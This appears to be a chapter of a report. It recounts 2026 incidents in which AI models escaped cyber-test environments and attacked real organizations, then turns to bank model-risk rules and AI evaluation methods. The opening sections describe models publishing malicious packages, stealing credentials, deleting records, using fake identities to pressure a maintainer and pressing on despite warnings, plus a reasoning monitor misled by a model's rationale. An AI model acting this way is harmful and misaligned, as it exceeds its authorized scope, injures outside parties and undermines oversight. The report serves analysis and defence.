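On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, among records the first search had missed. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

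Irregular, an outside contractor, had built all four exercises. Anthropic believed they had no internet connection and told the models so, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models could attack.

| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public repository | 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used one security company's credentials to enter its database |
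| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | It took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application | Unauthorized access, until the model concluded that the company was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Unauthorized access, which Anthropic provisionally judged no worse than in the other cases |

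By the end of July, Anthropic had gotten in touch with two of the first three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had been exposed to a risk that its own records did not show, as UBS had been with its super-senior tranches.

Meta had a similar accident with its model Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by its evaluation partner for letting the model reach the internet. The model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to a Meta statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The French article *L'IA «Muse Spark» de Meta a exploité une faille de sécurité* reports that the partner was again Irregular. Two developers had therefore relied on the same contractor to keep their tests offline, much as many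 banks had relied on the same few bond insurers.

In September, Google said one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems, according to an NBC News report cited in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

### Connected on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, gave models internet access during a cybersecurity exercise so that they would have what a capable human attacker would have. It expected them to use the connection to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how models went beyond the exercise between July 25 and 28.

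AISI had turned off the developers' cyber safeguards and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. With earlier models, the need for this instruction hadn't been clear. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, but Mythos 5 sometimes went outside those limits even with the correct instructions.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

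Some runs also affected later ones. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Evaluators often treat repeated runs as independent when they calculate the probability of failure, but this assumption is wrong if one run can leave behind something that helps the next.

### Did the models think the targets were simulated?

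In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning often repeated this. In September, Anthropic changed its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, acknowledging that it had been too quick to treat the models' statements as proof of their beliefs.

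Anthropic now considers the behavior misaligned. It found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described new evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

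Researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, they added hints that the target was real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as without the hints.

A direct statement that the system was on the public internet worked better. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. In another test, the model stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. It stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

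Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model stopped on its own in the original run but kept going in most replays, so it may have stopped by chance.

AISI's replays of its own incident were more worrying. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that Mythos 5 received just before it submitted the malicious code, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25. Yet when researchers asked the model directly, it usually said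 the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same case independently. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the attack from its middle or later stages, Mythos 5 stopped by itself only 2% of the time. It stopped 5% of the time in a separate test with added evidence that the developers were real.

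A clear statement may have worked in one incident but not the other because of where and when it appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the newest output, before the model had committed to its plan, whereas AISI put its information in a summary of past work, when the attack was under way. If a model's own recent actions can outweigh an instruction, both differences would have made AISI's information less effective. The replays may also exaggerate the problem, because they began from records in which the model had already chosen a harmful course, and another AI model simulated the responses to its actions.

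### The set-up and the model were both at fault

AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior. If the models had had no internet access, they could not have attacked anyone outside the tests. Anthropic also found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

But different models behave very differently in the same set-up. Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

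| Model | Share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The differences between these rates suggest that the set-up alone does not explain the attacks, but the rates are not a reliable safety ranking. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, not because it thought an attack would be wrong. The newer Claude models often suspected they were in an alignment test, so they might behave worse elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, which makes its 32% rate hard to interpret.

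Practical obstacles will also stop fewer attacks as models improve. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the hardest practice network AISI had built.

A capability score from one of these tests could still be correct, since a model that breaks into a real company can certainly hack. But running the test was also a use of the model, with its own tools, permissions and missing safeguards, and the testers had not adequately evaluated that use. Mythos 5 was sound for finding ways into computer systems but not for working unsupervised within limits, and better use of its hacking score would not have corrected that.

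The bank models in the earlier cases could cause harm only through people's decisions. When UBS underestimated its value at risk, the error did damage because people relied on it when they bought and kept securities. Mythos 5 harmed a security company before anyone had a test result to act on. This difference between systems that advise and systems that act also exists within finance, because banks run programs that trade automatically.

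This difference changes what an institution has to control. UBS could have limited its traders' purchases, whatever its risk model calculated. In Anthropic's incidents, a model worked for 10 to 34 hours, choosing and carrying out each step without human approval. The testers needed to limit what it could reach and have a person or an automated system monitor it and be able to stop it.

### Closing off the tests

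AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by October 1. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring while tests run, a review of how it designs them, and tighter control of internet access, which staff now have to justify instead of granting by default. AISI wrote in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that test environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected".

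Anthropic set requirements for contractors that test unreleased models without safeguards. It also added an exercise with no permitted solution to its own tests, which had never included one that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In trials, its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

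OpenAI's problem was different because its models had defeated controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent then reached the internet from a training environment in September and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

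OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, it described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Under these rules, OpenAI keeps frontier training off the live internet and uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behavior.

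OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a person or monitor deciding to intervene. It is designed to stop the output even if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to detect a problem. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the first alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Anthropic took months to discover its January incident. OpenAI's rules partly address this delay by automatically stopping a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

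Safer tests may be less informative about how a model behaves in real use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes testing the model for similar attacks in a complete simulation before its release. The test could not harm anyone outside it, but the model usually described the results it received as fake. Evaluators could make the simulation more convincing, which is hard, or allow a few tightly controlled connections to real services, each of which gives the model another possible way out.

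## Bank rules on model use since 2008

Bank supervisors have been revising their rules on models for more than 25 years, while AI companies have only begun to write rules for how they test and use their own. In May 2000 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance that focused on validation, which means checking that a model performs as expected. But a bank could validate a model properly and still use it for the wrong purpose. After the 2008 crisis, US supervisors extended their guidance to cover how banks use models, and the Federal Reserve began testing large banks with its own models.

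### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, traces model risk to two sources. A model may contain errors that make its output inaccurate, or people may use it wrongly or misunderstand its limits. S&P's default estimates for BBB mortgage securities came from errors in the model, while AIG's reliance on a default model was misuse.

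Under SR 11-7, the staff who validate a model should generally have no role in building or using it and no stake in the result. They examine its design, check that any extension beyond its original scope is valid, and compare its output with actual outcomes. This comparison, called outcomes analysis, can include counting the days on which losses exceed value at risk (VaR). The supervisors also wanted banks to review every model at least once a year and keep an inventory of all models in use, in development or recently retired.

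When a model is hard to test because there is little data or no market price, banks should tell senior managers about its limits and consider adjusting its output, restricting its use or relying on other methods as well. This advice would have applied to UBS in 2006, when it decided from a short price history that 3% protection was enough.

The central idea of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a bank's reviewers find 90% of the serious faults in its models and report 90% of what they find, but managers fix only 20% of the reported faults. The bank fixes about 16% of the serious faults. If reviewers found every serious fault, that would rise only to 18%, but if managers instead fixed 60% of the reported faults, it would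 rise to 49%. If Haessig's account of UBS is right, its risk analysts were competent enough to doubt an implausibly low loss estimate but had no influence.

### The 2026 replacement

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling, and says the agencies wanted to fit model risk management to each bank's size and risks. Some of the old advice had apparently become routine. In 2025 the OCC had already told small banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

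In the new guidance, SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe a model's risk in terms of three things. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, including its complexity, assumptions and data. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the output, and purpose is how important the model's task is. A simple model that guides a $50 billion portfolio can therefore deserve more scrutiny than a complicated one that guides a small portfolio. A bank may only need to list less important models, monitor them and watch for changes that would make them matter more.

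This is a sensible way to spend reviewers' time, but it depends heavily on how a bank measures exposure. The agencies suggest portfolio size as one measure. By that measure, the analysis behind UBS's super-senior hedges would have ranked among the bank's most important models. If UBS had used its own risk reports, the exposure would have looked close to zero, because the faulty analysis had removed the tranches from those reports.

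When a bank extends a model to a new use, the agencies advise it to consider analyzing that use further and to review its existing controls. S&P's CDO team needed to do this when it used a correlation meant for companies on mortgage securities. Banks should also assess risk across models that share data, methods or assumptions. If three independent checks each miss a fault 20% of the time, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If the checks rest on the same wrong assumption, as UBS's did, they may all miss it together.

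SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge, but it relaxes several of the older expectations:

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any method that turns data or expert judgment into quantitative estimates using theories and assumptions | Only "complex" methods; simple spreadsheet arithmetic does not count |
| Who validates it | Generally staff with no part in building or using it | No set arrangement; the rigor of the review matters more than the organization chart |
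| How often banks review it | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions allowed, subject to controls such as deadlines for finishing validation and limits on use | Acceptable in urgent cases, with suitable controls |

Banks could abuse the provision for urgent cases. JPMorgan's investment office could have called its need for a new VaR model urgent in January 2012, because its portfolio had broken a limit. But the agencies suggest that a bank in such a case limit the model's use or monitor the model more closely. A ban on growing the portfolio until validation was complete would have removed most of the reason to hurry.

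The agencies also state that they will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow SR 26-2, which sets no enforceable standards. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. An examiner who finds a doubtful assumption therefore has to argue that it makes the bank unsafe, and that is much easier to argue after the bank has lost money.

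### AI under the bank rules

SR 26-2 covers older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the hardest questions about agents on their own.

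In April the OCC said the agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information about model risk and banks' use of AI. The request was still planned as of July 9, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. They made a similar request in March 2021, as ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported, but that was before ChatGPT existed.

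Bank examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On November 4, the OCC issued a framework to help examiners, titled *Super Intelligence* (2026) after a recent executive order's term for AI. The framework creates no requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

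The framework is much more about use than technical quality. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. In its example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. A bank might also record what a system is not designed to do, which data and systems it may reach, and when a person must step in. A similar record would have helped the testers who ran Mythos 5 with an open internet connection and no definite list of permitted targets.

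### The use test

The international capital rules known as Basel II address misuse too. They let a bank calculate its capital from its own estimates of default only if those estimates also play an essential role in approving loans, managing risk and allocating capital, a condition supervisors call the use test. A bank cannot qualify with a rating system built only to produce capital figures, and it must have used a broadly similar system for at least three years.

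The test is meant to make it expensive for a bank to understate its risk. In the earlier example of $100 million in company loans, reporting a 1% default rate instead of the true 2% cuts required capital by about $1.8 million. If capital costs the bank 10 cents a year more per dollar than borrowed money, the false rate saves it $180,000 a year. But if the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, its expected losses are $900,000 a year, not the $450,000 implied by the reported rate. If the bank actually used the 1% estimate to set its interest rates, it would charge $450,000 a year too little, which is more than it saved on capital.

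In practice, a bank can avoid much of that cost. Basel II lets it use different estimates for different purposes, because a good estimate for one may be wrong for another. Capital calculations use the chance of default over one year, for example, while the price of a ten-year loan should reflect all ten. The bank has to document such differences and justify them to its supervisor. The German banks that Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied were subject to the use test, yet they charged higher interest on loans that their models rated as safer. Supervisors could check for this pattern by comparing a bank's interest rates with its reported default estimates.

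The use test also does nothing about sincere mistakes, and it may make them more expensive. UBS believed the risk figures it used to run its business, and Silicon Valley Bank acted consistently with its new assumption about depositors when it removed hedges. Although the test discourages gaming, it can encourage banks to trust their models too much, because a bank can pass with a terrible model as long as it relies on the model enough.

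In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a blunter safeguard, a floor under the results of banks' own models. Once fully in force, it prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk, which determine its required capital) from falling below 72.5% of the figure under the standard rules. Those rules usually require $8 million of capital for $100 million of loans to unrated companies, so the floor for a bank with only such loans would be $5.8 million per $100 million. If that bank reported a 1% default rate, it would need $7.4 million, and the floor would have no effect. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a model that understates risk, but it still allows smaller gains.

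### How a stress test sets capital

In a supervisory stress test, the Federal Reserve chooses a bad scenario and uses its own models to estimate each large bank's losses. A bank cannot lower the estimate by changing its internal model, which is how JPMorgan's investment office lowered its VaR.

The scenario for 2026 has unemployment rising to a peak of 10%, house prices falling by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). It covers 32 banks. The Federal Reserve specifies 28 economic variables in all, and its models convert them into losses. For a pool of mortgages, the basic calculation is

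loss = amount owed × share that defaults × share lost on each default

If a bank holds $50 billion of mortgages, 6% default and the bank loses 30% of each defaulted loan, it loses $900 million. The models add up losses across the bank and subtract them from its projected revenue to find how far its capital would fall. The result sets a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + planned dividends

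The capital ratio is common equity divided by risk-weighted assets, and the formula divides four quarters of dividends by the same assets. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of equity and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. In the scenario it loses $7 billion and earns $4 billion after expenses, so its ratio falls 3 points to 9%. If it plans to pay $500 million in dividends, that adds 0.5%, for a buffer of 3.5%. The basic minimum is another 4.5%, so the bank needs at least $8 billion of equity to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses, though the very largest banks need more.

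For banks with large trading businesses, the test also includes a sudden fall in market prices. It counts a security's loss in value even if no one defaults, and AIG's model left out such losses. In the test, some banks must also absorb the failure of their largest trading partner, a danger UBS underestimated when it relied on bond insurers.

A stress test can underestimate losses even when its scenario is severe. UBS reportedly tested a fall in US property prices close to the one in the 2026 scenario, but its calculation of the resulting losses was far too optimistic. Supervisors now do this calculation instead of the banks, so an error in the supervisors' models affects the results for every bank at once.

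### The dispute over publishing the models

Banks long complained that they could not see how the Federal Reserve reached the stress test results that determined how much capital they needed. In 2024 this complaint led to a lawsuit alleging that the models were opaque and their results volatile (Hintze, 2026). The Federal Reserve announced in December 2024 that it would propose changes. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, later regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

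In its formal proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve opened its models to public comment and published their equations, coefficients, assumptions and known limits. It also proposed to ask for comments on each year's scenario and on every material change to a model before using them. A change would be material if it could move any one bank's capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points ($200 million for the invented bank above) or the average bank's by 0.1 points.

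Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo to the Federal Reserve's board, that publishing the supervisors' methods could help academics and analysts find mistakes, investors judge banks better, and banks work out in advance how a new line of business would affect their buffers. They also acknowledge that publication could encourage a "model monoculture", in which banks adopt the supervisors' methods and blind spots, and that the comment process could delay changes while risks build up in areas that the test treats mildly.

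Suppose the published model projects that one kind of loan will lose 8% in the scenario and another kind 3%, but both would really lose 8%. If the invented bank replaces $2 billion of the first kind with $2 billion of the second, its projected losses fall by $100 million and its required buffer by 0.1 percentage points, although its actual risk hasn't changed. The bankers who ran optimizers on S&P's software found similar weaknesses and filled CDOs with assets that exploited them. Banks in the stress test have a stronger reason to be careful because they keep the loans, but UBS also kept its tranches, and that didn't prevent its losses.

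Secrecy offered only limited protection against gaming. Banks saw their results every year, and the Federal Reserve already published some information about the models' structure and main variables, so a bank with good analysts could guess much about how the models worked. Publishing the equations also lets outsiders check whether banks are buying the assets that get the most favorable results in the models, and it seems worth the risk. The promise to seek comment before every material change is harder to defend, because the banks with the most to lose from a correction would have the strongest reason to argue against it.

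The proposal does block one simple way to game the test, which is to rearrange holdings after reading the draft scenarios. The Federal Reserve would release the drafts around October 15 but test the assets that banks held on September 30. The old date of December 31 would have left banks time to adjust.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized that year's stress test scenario and voted to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. The 2026 test therefore could not raise or lower the buffers. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the test used the methodology published in June 2025.

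### The record

There is little direct evidence that any of these rules reduced the misuse of models. The Federal Reserve points out that the capital ratios of the tested banks have more than doubled since 2009 and their common equity has grown by over $1 trillion. The added capital is probably the most valuable change since the crisis, but it mainly helps banks survive their mistakes, and they can still misuse models just as often.

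The effect of SR 11-7 is especially hard to measure because it applied to most large banks at once. Begley and colleagues found that banks' losses exceeded VaR on very few days after 2009, but this could reflect calmer markets just as easily as banks modeling risk more honestly. The FDIC did not adopt the guidance until 2017, so a researcher might compare its banks with similar ones under the OCC and the Federal Reserve. That comparison would provide little evidence about the largest banks, which mostly answer to the latter two agencies.

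JPMorgan switched to its flawed VaR model only nine months after SR 11-7 appeared. Separate reviewers had approved the model, but they had been pressed to hurry.

SR 11-7 advised caution where data were scarce, but Silicon Valley Bank, which had little data on its depositors, chose a more favorable assumption. The bank failed before its first supervisory stress test, though the usual scenario would probably not have exposed the problem. The Federal Reserve models its scenarios on past US recessions, in which interest rates typically fell, and falling rates would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. The test also measures whether a bank has enough capital, not whether it could pay depositors who all want their money on the same day. In 2024 the Federal Reserve tried additional scenarios that included rising rates and more expensive deposits, but these did not affect any bank's capital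 requirement.

Supervisors saw Silicon Valley Bank exceed its interest-rate limits more than a year before it failed, but they did not make it reduce the risk. SR 26-2 gives examiners less basis for requiring a bank to do so. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Restoring the old powers would help only if examiners used them sooner than they did with Silicon Valley Bank.

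## Ways to evaluate AI in use

To apply the OCC's new framework well, bank examiners need tests of AI systems as people use them. These tests cover the model, the product around it, the people who rely on it, the institution they work for, and how that institution rewards them. They measure people's decisions and what happens afterward, such as whether a borrower repays a loan.

A model's output can be a poor guide to these results. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reports issuing a refund. Neither the report nor a log of the agent's request to the payment system proves that the money moved, so evaluators have to check the account. They also have to compare the payment with the customer's request and the company's policy to judge whether the agent should have made it.

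### Describing the use before testing it

Evaluators can't test how an AI system is used until someone has written down what that use is. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes one way to write it down. A team interviews the people who will use the system or live with its decisions, reads the organization's procedures, and works out how the system could change what people do. The team then writes a "Context Brief" that sets out the intended and likely uses, the decision the evaluation has to inform, the outcomes to measure, and what is still unknown.

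Their example is a rail operator that wants an AI tool to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. The vendor could report how well the rankings predict success in the job. But busy recruiters may read only the top of the list, so an applicant ranked 60th could miss out on the job without anyone deciding to reject them. An evaluator who knew this would check the rankings and also watch how recruiters used them. This illustration doesn't show that organizations with such a brief make better decisions.

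Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule so that a company can try an AI product under supervision. One company, Doctronic, has an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) bars Doctronic from using the exemption for anything outside its written proposal. Each month, the company must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied and how often doctors agreed with each kind of decision, and submit a random sample of cases. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

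A written description can cover only the uses its writers think of, so it helps to ask people who do the work. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) asked experts from US financial firms to fill in a worksheet about how they might use AI. The worksheet covered the task, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the good and bad effects they expected, and how they would measure success. The experts suggested uses such as writing credit memos and reporting suspicious transactions. The researchers used a language model to expand these ideas into 107 detailed scenarios, and people reviewed its output at each of three stages.

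Practitioners know about deadlines and shortcuts that developers wouldn't guess, but they are less able to imagine events that nobody in their trade has seen. A UBS trader in 2006 could have described a bad quarter for mortgage securities, but probably not one in which the firms insuring them also ran out of money. A language model that fills in the details may also produce mostly typical cases. The 107 scenarios can be used to build tests, but a bank can't yet use them to determine whether a system is safe to use.

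### Field tests and randomized trials

Once evaluators have realistic tasks, they can watch people attempt them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications. NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts, then had people try to make them break their rules (red teaming), and then had people use them for ordinary tasks (field testing). Assessors labeled the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

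NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. A higher score means more risk, up to a maximum of 10:

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that avoids spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The trip planner looked safest when tested with NIST's five scripted prompts and riskier when people used it. The meal planner showed the opposite pattern. Its script repeated a request for the same Fourth of July barbecue with new conditions, including a nut allergy, celiac disease and "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users may have made easier requests.

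Part of the gap could come from the scoring, because only the field scores include questionnaire answers. But assessors answered the same five questions about both kinds of conversation. The trip planner scored worse in the field on all five, and the meal planner scored better there on four. With so few scripted prompts, chance could still explain much of these differences.

ARIA's field testers worked in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions". They were told to suppose that they wanted to plan a meal, and they reported on a questionnaire how likely they were to cook it. Nobody checked whether they did, or whether anyone with an allergy became ill. In 111 of 741 judgments during early labeling, assessors could not tell from the conversations whether an application had broken its rules.

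In *Reality Check* (2025), Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues recommend red teaming to find failures and field testing to learn how widespread they are in regular use. If ten attackers each get a chatbot to reveal a customer's address, the company has found a fault to fix but learned little about how often the chatbot reveals addresses in ordinary conversations. Palia and colleagues warn that companies can, without noticing, move from claiming that a failure can happen to claiming how often it happens.

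A field test also can't tell an institution how people would have managed without the AI. A randomized trial can, because it assigns people by chance to use the system or not. In the Oxford medical trial, that comparison revealed that people with chatbots did no better than people with a search engine. The main practical difficulty is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

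n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the average rate of the outcome in the two groups. A lender that wanted to detect a rise in defaults from 4% to 5% would need about 6,900 loans in each group. A company that wanted to detect a rise in serious harm from one user in 10,000 to two would need about 240,000 users in each.

Some effects take years to appear. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that a good prediction doesn't always lead to a good decision in fields such as banking and medicine, partly because a prediction can change the person it is about. A firm that a model rates as risky may have to pay more interest, which may push it into default. Narayanan recommended randomized trials that run for years. But the developer may have replaced the model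 several times by the time such a trial ends, so the trial is most useful for questions about people and institutions that will outlast the model.

### Utah's staged prescriptions

An institution that can't wait years for a trial can release a system in stages and let it do more as evidence arrives. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score. It refers severe or complicated cases to a doctor. For everyone else, it can prescribe only from a list of approved treatments that go on the skin.

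*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which doctors approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before it takes effect. The AI issues the next 400 itself, and doctors review them afterward. After those 500, doctors check a weekly sample.

These numbers suit a low-risk treatment but would be far too small for a dangerous one. If doctors find no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (with 95% confidence), because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 5%. After 500 without an error, the upper limit is 0.6%. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 prescriptions, and doctors later check a tenth of them at random. Over the next 10,000 prescriptions, the AI will make about ten such mistakes, and there is a 37% chance that the doctors will see none of them.

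Sampling works better for noticing a general decline in a system's performance than for catching rare mistakes. Utah deals with rare mistakes mostly by limiting the harm they can do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office is less willing to test systems whose wrong answers would be more serious and harder to undo. No prescribing pilot has included controlled substances.

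Before a company can move forward, its AI ordinarily also has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it. Agreement is an imperfect measure, because a clinician who sees the AI's answer first may simply accept it, and one who sees only the same photographs may make the same mistake. Utah could deal with the first problem by having doctors record their own decisions on some cases before they see the AI's answer.

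The state has already had to fix one of its stages. Originally, Doctronic's AI could advance to the next stage after handling 250 renewals in total. It might have reached that number mostly with a few common drugs, then started renewing drugs on which no doctor had checked its work. The revised agreement requires 250 renewals for each group of medications. The state also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

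After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. None of the reported disagreements between the AI and its supervising clinicians was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team found potential weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

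At that point a clinician was still authorizing every request, so the clean record reflected the work of both the AI and the clinicians. It would have been just as clean if the clinicians had caught a dangerous error every day. The disagreements are more useful evidence because they suggest what the AI would have done alone. Waiting to measure benefits is understandable but awkward, because a state can't judge how much risk is worth accepting without knowing how much patients gain.

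### Waymo's average

Outcome monitoring works best where outcomes appear quickly and are easy to count, as with car crashes. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. On November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets.

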